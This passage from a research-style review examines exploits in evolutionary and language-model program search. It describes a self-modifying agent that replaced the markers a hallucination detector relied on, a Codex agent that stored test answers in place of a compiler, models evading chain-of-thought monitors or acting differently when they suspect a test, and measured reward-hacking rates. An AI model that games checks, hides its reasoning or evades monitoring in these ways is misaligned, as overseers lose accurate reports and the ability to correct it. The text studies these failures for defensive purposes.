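| 300 | almost never | almost never | 5% |

It takes about 3/*p* tests to have a 95% chance of catching an organism that performs the task with probability *p*. More tests can select for a lower *p*, but an organism that seldom performs the task also gains little from it. A rough measure of its expected gain is the chance of passing all *k* tests times the share of the time it performs the task, or *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = *kp*, so the gain is greatest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

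With one test, the best *p* is 1/2, and the expected gain is 25% of what an unchecked organism would get from always performing the task. With nine tests, the best *p* is 1/10 and the gain is 3.9%. With 99 tests, the best *p* is 1/100 and the gain is 0.37%. Repeated testing therefore greatly reduces the gain from evasion but never brings it to zero. At the best *p*, more than a third of the evaders pass, however many tests there are. These figures also leave out what happens after an organism passes. Ofria's system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so one that passed could leave many exact copies that never faced a test.

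Valid candidates take up most of the testing time because they have to go through every test, while invalid ones are rejected at their first failure. At ten seconds per test, 300 tests take 50 minutes. Adding tests also increases the chance of rejecting a valid candidate. If each test wrongly rejects 1% of valid candidates, independently of the others, 30 tests reject 26% of them.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because even an organism that slows down in a separate test has to replicate fast in the population to benefit from its speed.

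Comparing each organism with the original ancestor, rather than only with its parent, also prevents slow drift. Suppose a check has to tolerate 1% increases in speed because its measurements are noisy. If it compares organisms only with their parents, a lineage can gain 1% at each of 100 steps and end up 2.7 times as fast. If it compares every organism with the original ancestor, the lineage can never be more than 1% faster.

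In a program search, the evaluator can follow the same principle by checking the run it scores. If it checks a GPU kernel's answers in one run and times the kernel in another, the kernel may do the work only in the first. Checking the outputs of the timed runs prevents this.

### An agent that removed the markers

A program can also defeat a check by changing the code that the check relies on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) describes a case involving self-modifying coding agents that ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of its earlier work grew very long, the model tended to write a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without making the call. In one example it produced a log of six successful unit tests that had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later acted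 as if its changes had passed the tests.

The researchers set the system to solve the problem of imitated tool calls. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. On each task, it earned one point if the log had no imitated calls, and then a second if the model used tools every time the agent called it. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, out of a maximum of 2.

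In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67. Changes in its lineage had improved the record of tool use and included several attempts to stop the model from inventing tool calls, such as deleting imitated calls from its text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model could still invent tool calls. The detector couldn't catch them because the agent's code had replaced the markers it searched for with a different format, although the agent had been instructed not to change them.

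The researchers had hidden the detection functions from the agents because they had found that exploits were more frequent when agents could see these functions, though they give no figures. Hiding the functions was not enough here, since the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

Sakana AI credits the lineage record with making the exploit easy to detect. The record shows which lines each modification changed, so a reader can see the markers disappear without understanding the whole agent. Researchers can also use it to discard the faulty agent and its descendants and continue from an earlier one. But someone has to read the record to notice the exploit, and in an unattended run nobody would have done so before the end.

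This evidence comes from one run, and the paper describes one such agent in detail. Sakana AI mentions "some cases" without giving a number, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

In a safer design, the program that executes the tools would keep its own log, outside the code that agents can edit. The evaluator could then check the model's reported tool calls against the log. It should also treat missing markers as a failure whenever the log contains a tool call. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and agents can't modify that part.

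### How selection weakens a detector

A check that determines which programs become parents is part of what the search optimises, even if it isn't in the fitness function. Suppose a search produces 1,000 exploits and a detector can recognise 950 of them. If the search only logs the detector's results, the detector will still recognise about 95% of exploits, as long as the search keeps producing the same mix.

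Now suppose the search removes every candidate that the detector flags. The only exploits left are the 50 it misses, and their descendants will mostly inherit whatever hides them. The detector may soon miss almost all the exploits in the population, although its code is unchanged and no program has tried to deceive it. The number of flagged candidates also falls, which can be mistaken for success.

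A check used only for audit doesn't have this effect within a run, but it can when people repeatedly act on its results. Suppose 20% of runs end with a valid program and 80% with an exploit, and the audit catches 90% of the exploits. Each run then has a 72% chance of ending with an exploit that the audit rejects and an 8% chance of ending with one that passes. If an experimenter repeats the run until something passes, the audit becomes a selection step, and the experimenter ends up with an exploit 8/28 of the time, or about 29%.

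It is better to use a failed audit to find out what went wrong. If the experimenter repairs the evaluator so that 80% of runs end with a valid program, the chance that a program passing the audit is an exploit falls to 2/82, or about 2%.

### Whether to feed the results back

A detector that only writes to a log can't stop an exploit from taking over the population, and an unattended run may then use most of its budget on worthless programs. But letting the detector influence the search selects for exploits that it misses.

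The objection is best known from the training of language models. Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. *monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that this has helped detect reward hacking during training. But if training penalises whatever the monitor flags, a model may learn to cheat without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such monitoring may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

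In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose making a model's reasoning easier to monitor by adding a training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This stage does not use a monitor, so the model gets no reward for evading one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

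These results don't transfer directly to program search, where the language model that writes the mutations usually doesn't change. Any adaptation is in the population and in the prompts that contain earlier programs, so the experimenter can remove it by restarting from a clean program. Training changes the model itself, which may then keep evading checks in later uses. Acting on a detector's results is therefore less risky in program search, provided the language model doesn't see the detector's reasons. If the prompt includes the fact that a candidate was "rejected for opening the test file", the model may write the next one to get the same information less obviously.

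The risk also depends on how closely the check matches what the experimenter wants. If an evaluator compares the protected code with the original character by character, a candidate can pass only by leaving that code unchanged, so adapting to this check does no harm. Adapting to a language model that judges whether a program looks honest can do harm, because a program can look honest without being so.

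Exact checks of this kind can therefore reject candidates throughout a run. If exploits would otherwise take over, the experimenter may also need to exclude candidates that a fallible detector flags, and keep a second, differently built detector only for auditing. If the first detector flags fewer candidates over time while the second finds as many exploits as before, the search is probably adapting to the first.

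Zhang and colleagues leave open whether human oversight should itself become an objective of the search. Language models could score programs according to human preferences without a person present. The researchers note problems with making this approach reliable and keeping it in line with changing human values. The score would also be another proxy for the search to exploit.

### Language models that suspect a test

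The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

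A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a more specific measure from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

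peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 responds more than the earlier Fable 5.1 to being told that its behaviour is being measured. The experiment gave both models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

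In Avida, organisms evolved the ability to recognise a particular test because it helped them survive that test, and changing the inputs made the ability useless. A language model can infer that it may be in a test the first time it encounters one, using general knowledge from its training and clues the experimenter may have missed, so randomising the inputs is less likely to be enough. But the model may then behave no differently, whereas in Avida recognition spread only because it changed how organisms behaved.

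A model used as a mutation operator may infer that it is being tested. The candidates it writes are ordinary programs that can't make this inference, but the model could write one that looks for signs of the evaluator, such as a familiar folder name or a fixed random seed, and behaves differently when it finds them. The experimenter can check for this by running the best candidates with those details changed to match the environment where they will be used. The experimenter can also repeat peralice's comparison in short trial runs, adding a line to half the prompts saying that people will inspect the programs, to see whether the model behaves differently when told this. If exploits are much rarer in the trials with that line, the experimenter shouldn't use those trials to predict how often exploits will occur without it.

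## Deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or an exploit

When a program passes every automatic check and scores far better than anyone expected, the result needs investigating, because it could be an exploit or a real improvement. Robert Feldt was right to be suspicious when his run produced working aircraft brakes almost at once. But rejecting AlphaEvolve's 48-step matrix multiplication because it beat a 56-year-old record would have meant throwing away a real improvement.

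### Correct results that looked wrong

Babak Hodjat tested a distributed computing platform called EC-Star on the *multiplexer* problem. A multiplexer has several data inputs and a few address inputs, and it must output whichever data input the address selects. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this correctly. The experimenters suspected that the solutions were exploiting a fault in the scoring, so they ran one on every possible input and found that it got every case right.

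The search had saved rules by using the order in which the platform evaluates them. For example, if each rule outputs a fixed value and the rules must work in any order, a multiplexer with one address input *a* and two data inputs, *d*₀ and *d*₁, needs four rules: output 1 if *a* = 0 and *d*₀ = 1, output 0 if *a* = 0 and *d*₀ = 0, and a similar pair using *d*₁ for *a* = 1. If the platform stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough: the two rules that output 1, followed by "otherwise, output 0". With three address inputs and eight data inputs, using the order reduces the number of rules needed from 16 to 9.

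In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage within two minutes. They first used a simulator to search for different gaits, which they classified by the percentage of time each foot touches the ground. With five levels per foot, from 0% to 100%, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search found gaits for about 13,000 of them and kept the fastest for each. A damaged robot then tried promising gaits from this set until one worked well enough.

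According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found a way for the robot to walk with all six feet off the ground the whole time, which the researchers had thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact before the flip didn't count.

The elbow-walking gait meets the condition as the researchers wrote it, but only in simulation. Cully and colleagues assigned low confidence to every gait in the collection until the real robot had tried it. Their physical trials support the method as a whole, but they don't show that a real robot can walk on its elbows. In those trials, a robot with one leg missing found gaits with a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

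Lehman and colleagues also classify an organism that counted its steps as a valid surprise. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, placed Avida's self-copying programs on winding paths of nutrient. An organism could sense only the cell it was standing on. Each new cell along the path doubled its bonus, and each step off the path halved it. Nothing marked the end, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to go one step too far and then stop. In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved a way to count its steps, which let it turn back before leaving a path of right turns and earn the full bonus.

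The organism had evolved on only four paths, and Grabowski and colleagues tested it on others. When they lengthened the right-turn path, the organism turned back before the end. It took the wrong direction at the first turning of an unfamiliar left-turn path. It reached the end of a long, unfamiliar right-turn path but failed to copy itself. The organism did count, but its counting was useful only on paths its ancestors had already encountered.

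### Results that worked only where they were tested

Evolved circuits can depend even more closely on their surroundings. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections a computer can change. The search scored every candidate on the chip itself instead of in simulation.

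Each candidate could use a block of 10 × 10 logic cells but no clock. This made the task hard because a cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. With 50 circuits per generation and about five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant. They may have acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

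The circuit's performance also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range that had occurred during the search, centred on 31°C at the chip's casing. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip, and tested this by moving it elsewhere on the same chip. Its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson's measurements suggest.

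A search for an *oscillator*, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, also produced radio receivers. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the search, which had a target of 25 kHz. The candidate circuits were built from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

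Ten of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the radio waves were steady enough to score well during the two milliseconds that the evaluator measured.

Judged as an oscillator, the radio is an exploit, because it would have no signal to amplify if someone switched the computers off. Bird and Layzell were more interested in how new kinds of sensor can arise, and for that purpose it was a discovery, because nobody had specified radio waves as an available input. Whether the other results are discoveries or exploits also depends on their intended use.

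| Result | A use for which it is a solution | A use for which it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| EC-Star's rules | running on the same platform | running on a platform that evaluates rules in another order |
| Elbow walking | moving a robot whose feet are damaged | carrying cargo on the robot's back |
| Step counter | studying how counting can evolve | following unfamiliar paths |
| Thompson's circuit | one chip in a room with a steady temperature | mass production |
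| Evolved radio | sensing nearby computers | generating a steady signal |

The experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down the conditions a result must work under before the run and including them in the evaluator. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson expected this to favour circuits that work under all the conditions, but was not certain it would succeed.

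### Checks in order of cost

Suppose a laboratory's surprising results include 20 exploits for every real discovery. If a check lets through all the discoveries and a tenth of the exploits, two exploits remain for each discovery. A second check with the same error rate leaves one exploit for every five discoveries, if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Repeating the same test removes far fewer exploits, so it makes sense to use different kinds of checks, starting with those that take the least time and money.

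**Looking at the behaviour** may take only minutes. A video showed the pole somersaulting, and another showed how a robot could walk without using its feet. An oscilloscope showed that the evolved radio was not oscillating steadily. But strange behaviour is not always bad. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots that drove towards a light, and many of them spun towards it instead of steering smoothly. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning coped better with differences between the robots and still worked at high speeds, where the classic hand-designed method failed.

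**One check is to test every case, if there are few enough.** A multiplexer with *k* address inputs has 2ᵏ data inputs, so it has 2 to the power (*k* + 2ᵏ) possible cases. That is 2,048 for *k* = 3, about a million for *k* = 4, and 137 billion for *k* = 5. At 10,000 tests per second, testing every case takes less than two minutes for *k* = 4 and more than five months for *k* = 5. When the full problem is too large, an exhaustive test of a smaller version can still reveal a fault in the method.

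**One test is to remove parts and see what breaks.** Thompson automated this with a program that chose a cell at random, held its output constant, scored the circuit again and kept the change if the score didn't drop. The program missed some cells because their individual effects were too small, although holding them all constant caused a noticeable loss. Thompson had to find these by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Software can also have parts whose individual effects are too small to detect. As with slow drift along a lineage, the remedy is to compare each reduced version with the original program as well as with the previous version.

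A surprising result may depend on something outside the candidate. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they had been using it as a path to earth. Other circuits oscillated until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The equivalent test for a program is to run it without the files, stored results and background services that happened to be present during the search.

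**One way to check a surprising result is to rerun it on other hardware and data.** In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded an evolved oscillator onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran on four such chips at frequencies within 6% of one another, so the chips were fairly similar and the evolved circuit must have depended on small differences between them. However, the evolved oscillator was poor to begin with, and its frequency could be wrong by 100 Hz even on its original chip.

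Held-out scores serve the same purpose for software, and a program can also be tested on an entirely new problem. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) evolves code that places and connects the parts of a circuit design on an FPGA. Code evolved for one design and run unchanged on others beat the standard program in 17 of 19 completed tests. Two designs gained most from the code evolved for them, so part of the improvement was specific to the design, but most of the evolved code was useful elsewhere.

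New data can also come from changing details that don't affect the mathematical problem, such as the names of a graph's points. Bérczi had the evaluator scramble each test case in several random ways and typically keep the worst score, or one close to it. A program that solves a case under nine labellings and fails under a tenth would average 90%, but its worst score would be zero.

**An expert may notice that a result violates a condition nobody wrote down**, as happened with Marc Schoenauer's impossible rock layouts. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. His system evolved several workable designs, and Lehman and colleagues report that a table built from one of them remained in use for nearly two decades. Asking an expert which condition a result violates is more informative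 than asking whether it looks right.

**It helps to have outsiders reproduce the result**, because they bring their own machines and assumptions. Other programmers corrected the speed-ups reported for the AI CUDA Engineer this way. Outsiders need the final program, the evaluator and a description of the test conditions. Repeating the search doesn't test the original result. For example, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a new tone discriminator, evolved on a modern chip. This is good evidence that such a search can solve Thompson's task, but it doesn't show whether Thompson's own circuit would work on another chip.

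### Proof

Proof is the strongest check for a mathematical result because it can cover infinitely many cases, while tests can cover only a finite number. One experiment with AlphaEvolve shows how much of the proving AI systems could do in 2025.

In the experiment, Georgiev and colleagues looked for small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. They worked in grids with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the opposite side. They wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so the evaluator built each candidate's sets for many large primes and averaged their sizes, adjusted for grid size.

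In three dimensions, the researchers combined three AI systems:

1. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct the sets. One works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.
2. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, worked out formulas for the sizes of the sets and proved them. The set from that program has at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points.
3. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For *p* = 5, for example, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, and a direct count also gives 53.
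4. In one case, where they wanted to be completely certain, AlphaProof translated the written proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Agreement for several primes made an error unlikely but left infinitely many primes untested. A Lean proof covers them all. The mathematical gain was small because the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and differed only in a smaller error term.

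In four dimensions, two of these checks couldn't be done. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof couldn't translate it into Lean. There was also no exact formula for the size of the set. Deep Think's estimate had an error proportional to *p*^(3/2), with no stated constant, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the actual sizes. They had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

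They also found that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was very close to a published one. A proof can establish that a construction works, but someone who knows the literature has to judge whether it is new.

AlphaProof succeeded only when the proof was fairly simple and Lean's library of existing mathematics already contained everything the proof needed. But by autumn 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

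### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, so 53 − 60 equals 0. If someone tries to express that a set has exactly 60 points by writing "its size minus 60 equals 0", Lean will accept a correct proof of this statement for a set of 53 points.

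A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. There is no even prime greater than 2, so any statement about all such primes is true.

Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, which are often much shorter than the proof. Trying the definitions on simple examples helps. For instance, a correct definition of a Kakeya set should include the whole grid and exclude a single point. The reader should also confirm that at least one object satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a proof should be run too, because it reveals any step assumed without proof.

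In an automated search, a person should finalize the formal statement of the theorem before the run and store it where candidates can't change it. Otherwise a candidate may succeed by weakening the theorem.

A proof about a physical device or a running program also depends on its mathematical model. An engineer could prove from a logic diagram of Thompson's circuit that the unconnected cells make no difference, because they have no path to the output, but the circuit on the real chip did not work properly without them.

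## Deciding how long a run may go without human attention

Frequent inspections take people's time, but infrequent ones let an exploit use more of the budget. The right interval depends on how often exploits occur, and the famous cases provide little evidence about that.

### What the old cases can predict

Lehman and colleagues call their 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that went as expected. If the 90 stories came from 1,000 searches, about one search in 11 produced a story. If they came from 100,000, about one in 1,100 did. The rate of exploits could be lower than the rate of stories, because some stories aren't about exploits, or higher, because many exploits surely never reached the mailing lists.

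Lehman and colleagues infer that surprises are common from the number and variety of the stories. They also suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises, which would help supply the missing count. Published papers can't supply it, because researchers usually report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others.

The cases are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a guide to how often each will happen. The 2026 program that kept its whole cache exploited the same kind of omission as the sorting program that returned an empty list. But a new search may have a different mutation operator, which would make some exploits more likely and others less likely.

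A search that makes small random edits can test billions of them. It readily finds flaws that take only one small change to exploit, including flaws nobody knew about, such as the errors in Sims's simulator. A language model writes far fewer candidates, but each can be a coherent program of hundreds of lines. It can read a test file and write a table of the expected answers. If one answer has ten characters, each with 100 possible values, a random edit has one chance in 10²⁰ of writing it correctly, and a typical AutoML-Zero experiment tested at most about 4 × 10¹² programs.

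Unlike a random edit, a language model can follow an instruction to respect a constraint. The effect depends on the wording, and in Vaid's experiments a single sentence about which programs the system accepts made cheating much more common. The model may also write candidates that are themselves search programs, as AlphaEvolve's often are, and these can find a rounding error as blindly as Sims's creatures did. People who run such systems should expect both exploits written by the model and exploits found by blind search.

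### How often visible gains are worthless

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured rates of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they later reprinted and extended in *SpecBench* (2026). All four researchers work at Weco AI, the company that built AIDE². The earlier study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model worked on 43 KernelBench tasks and ten ALE-Bench contest problems in five settings, with three runs of each combination, for a total of about 2,400 runs of 100 steps each.

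The study counts an optimisation as an exploit if it improves the visible score but not the held-out one. On KernelBench, the visible score is a kernel's speed-up in isolation, and the held-out score is the speed-up in training a whole model that uses the kernel. A kernel counts as an exploit if the visible speed-up is above 1 and the held-out speed-up is 1 or less, or if the held-out test fails. On ALE-Bench, the visible score comes from a limited set of test cases, and the held-out score comes from the full hidden set.

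By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were exploits.

Many of these cases may involve no cheating. Suppose an operation takes 1% of the training time and a new kernel really does double its speed. Training becomes 1/(0.99 + 0.005) ≈ 1.005 times as fast, and a timing error of 1% can hide that. The definition also includes kernels that work only for a narrow range of input sizes, and on ALE-Bench it includes ordinary overfitting. The rates therefore measure how often a visible gain failed to carry over, whatever the cause. Someone planning an unattended run still needs to know this, because selecting a worthless candidate wastes the budget whether or not the model cheated.

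The study also found that the problem grows during a run. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. (The abstract calls these figures percentages of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as this difference.) Zhao and colleagues think that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and that later ones increasingly select programs that exploit the visible score. Good results from a short run are therefore weak evidence that a run ten times as long will be equally sound.

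SpecBench applies a similar method to larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests check the same features in combination and add no new requirements. SpecBench defines the *reward hacking gap* as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in all, with several models and three search methods.

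The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their gaps varied widely. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The gap that one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide to how much attention a task needs.

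Deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest one, the coding agent Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through a standard compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier candidate in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

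Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database answered every visible query correctly but failed 65% of the held-out tests, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from joined tables. Only tests that combine features could have exposed this fault, whereas removing the standard compiler from the sandbox would have prevented the table described earlier.

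Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it on the compiler task by 25. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst runs got worse.

### Letting the model check its own run

If a model could detect its own exploits, a person could check the run less often. The earlier study tested this with *retrospection*, in which the model reads the history of its run, including code changes and scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If so, the verdict goes into the prompts for later steps. The table gives the exploit rates for the three models combined.

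| When the model reviews its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| after a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| after a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| after a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| after each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps seem to help while reviews after 10% or 20% don't, for no obvious reason. Chance may explain some of the differences, because each KernelBench figure comes from 387 runs of only 43 tasks, and each ALE-Bench figure from 90 runs of ten tasks. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on one benchmark and the highest on the other, even though it seems the most sensible policy.

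Retrospection did not change the scoring, so the search could still select an exploit that the model had identified. Self-critique may help a person decide which programs to read first, but these results don't justify reading programs less often.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

The evidence on whether stronger models need less attention is mixed. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write GPU kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed-up over the PyTorch reference, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In early experiments, a small 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference or called it from its own program.

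This score rewards copying the reference. A copy is correct and just as fast, so it scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while a newly written kernel that runs at half the reference's speed scores 0.8.

The training method strengthens the effect. It samples 16 answers to a task, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces each answer. If one answer is a copy and the other 15 score zero, the copy's result is √15 ≈ 3.9. If eight honest kernels score as high as the copy and the other seven answers score zero, the copy's result is only about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most when the model can't do the task honestly.

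Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, but some exploits persisted. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, the model combined only the simple ones and left the slow ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

In the Vesper experiment, by contrast, the detector flagged exploits only in the stronger model's runs. The earlier Weco study found that even three leading models did not rank consistently by exploit rate. Without retrospection, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). On SpecBench, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

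Exploits may become common when the model can find a flaw more easily than the next honest improvement, which would explain most of these results. The small model in *Kevin* could rarely write a correct kernel. Vesper's stronger model matched AlphaEvolve's circle packing within a tenth of its budget, after which hardly any honest improvement was left. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation. If it is right, a search needs most attention when the task is too hard for the model and when the score has almost reached its limit.

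### Close supervision or long autonomous runs

Lehman and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search in real-world systems needs careful supervision, especially when safety is at stake. They advise experimenters to look for exploits as an adversary would, to watch simulated solutions regularly, and to expect to fix the fitness function several times. They write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but that new simulations still surprise them.

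Srikanth and colleagues argue for long autonomous runs because each further improvement in research tends to take more human effort, and AIDE² shifts part of that work from engineers to computers. Its eight-day run produced an agent that scored higher than the one the engineers had built. However, they find the evolved agents complex and hard to interpret, and can't tell which parts improve performance.

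The AIDE² run shows how a person could supervise a long search without watching all of it. Someone who read only the seven accepted rewrites would have read less than one a day, instead of about 12. The search could continue while they read, because they could undo a bad rewrite by restarting from the agent before it.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes another compromise. The system improved its output code by itself, but the code that directed its agents changed only when a person decided it should. People could question a separate agent that inspected the search without disturbing it. Someone checked in at least once a day, and the longest stretch without a human message was about 21 hours. A campaign can therefore last much longer than the system ever runs unattended.

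Direct evidence that supervision improves results is scarce. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they describe as continuous human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, against a median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task. But the supervised project had used a suite of more than 900 test programs, which supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests, while the autonomous agents had only 46 visible tests. Most of the supervised compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs. The suite had never tested for this, so a supervisor relying on its results would have missed the problem.

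Large laboratories still devote a lot of human attention to code that AI writes. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). These statements are compatible, since AI can speed up work that people still direct, but neither shows how long a search can safely run alone.

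### Starting short

Kramár and colleagues recommend several AlphaEvolve runs of increasing length, with more workers each time. Their practice suggests this procedure:

1. Build the evaluator, and add some measurements that the search doesn't optimise.
2. Run a short pilot.
3. Compare the visible score with the other measurements, read the leading programs, and find out why any measurement lags behind.
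4. Repair the evaluator and repeat the pilot until it reveals no new fault.
5. Start a longer run with more workers, and fix the bottlenecks that appear only at that scale.
6. Inspect the results again before each further increase.

They warn that building and repairing the evaluator takes a lot of work. But a fault found in a pilot wastes much less time than one found after several days of searching.

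Some problems appear only late in a run. In Kramár and colleagues' long AlphaEvolve run, the best late programs began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect that a prompt asking for crazy ideas caused this. They kept a simple evolved probe from early in the run and a complicated one from the end. The two had practically the same median performance on a different model and different data, so the added complexity brought no clear benefit there.

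Lehman and colleagues describe *bloat*, in which evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing. This code protects a program's descendants, because a random change is less likely to hit anything important. The programs keep growing until testing them makes the search extremely slow. In another experiment, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short term but prevented later improvement.

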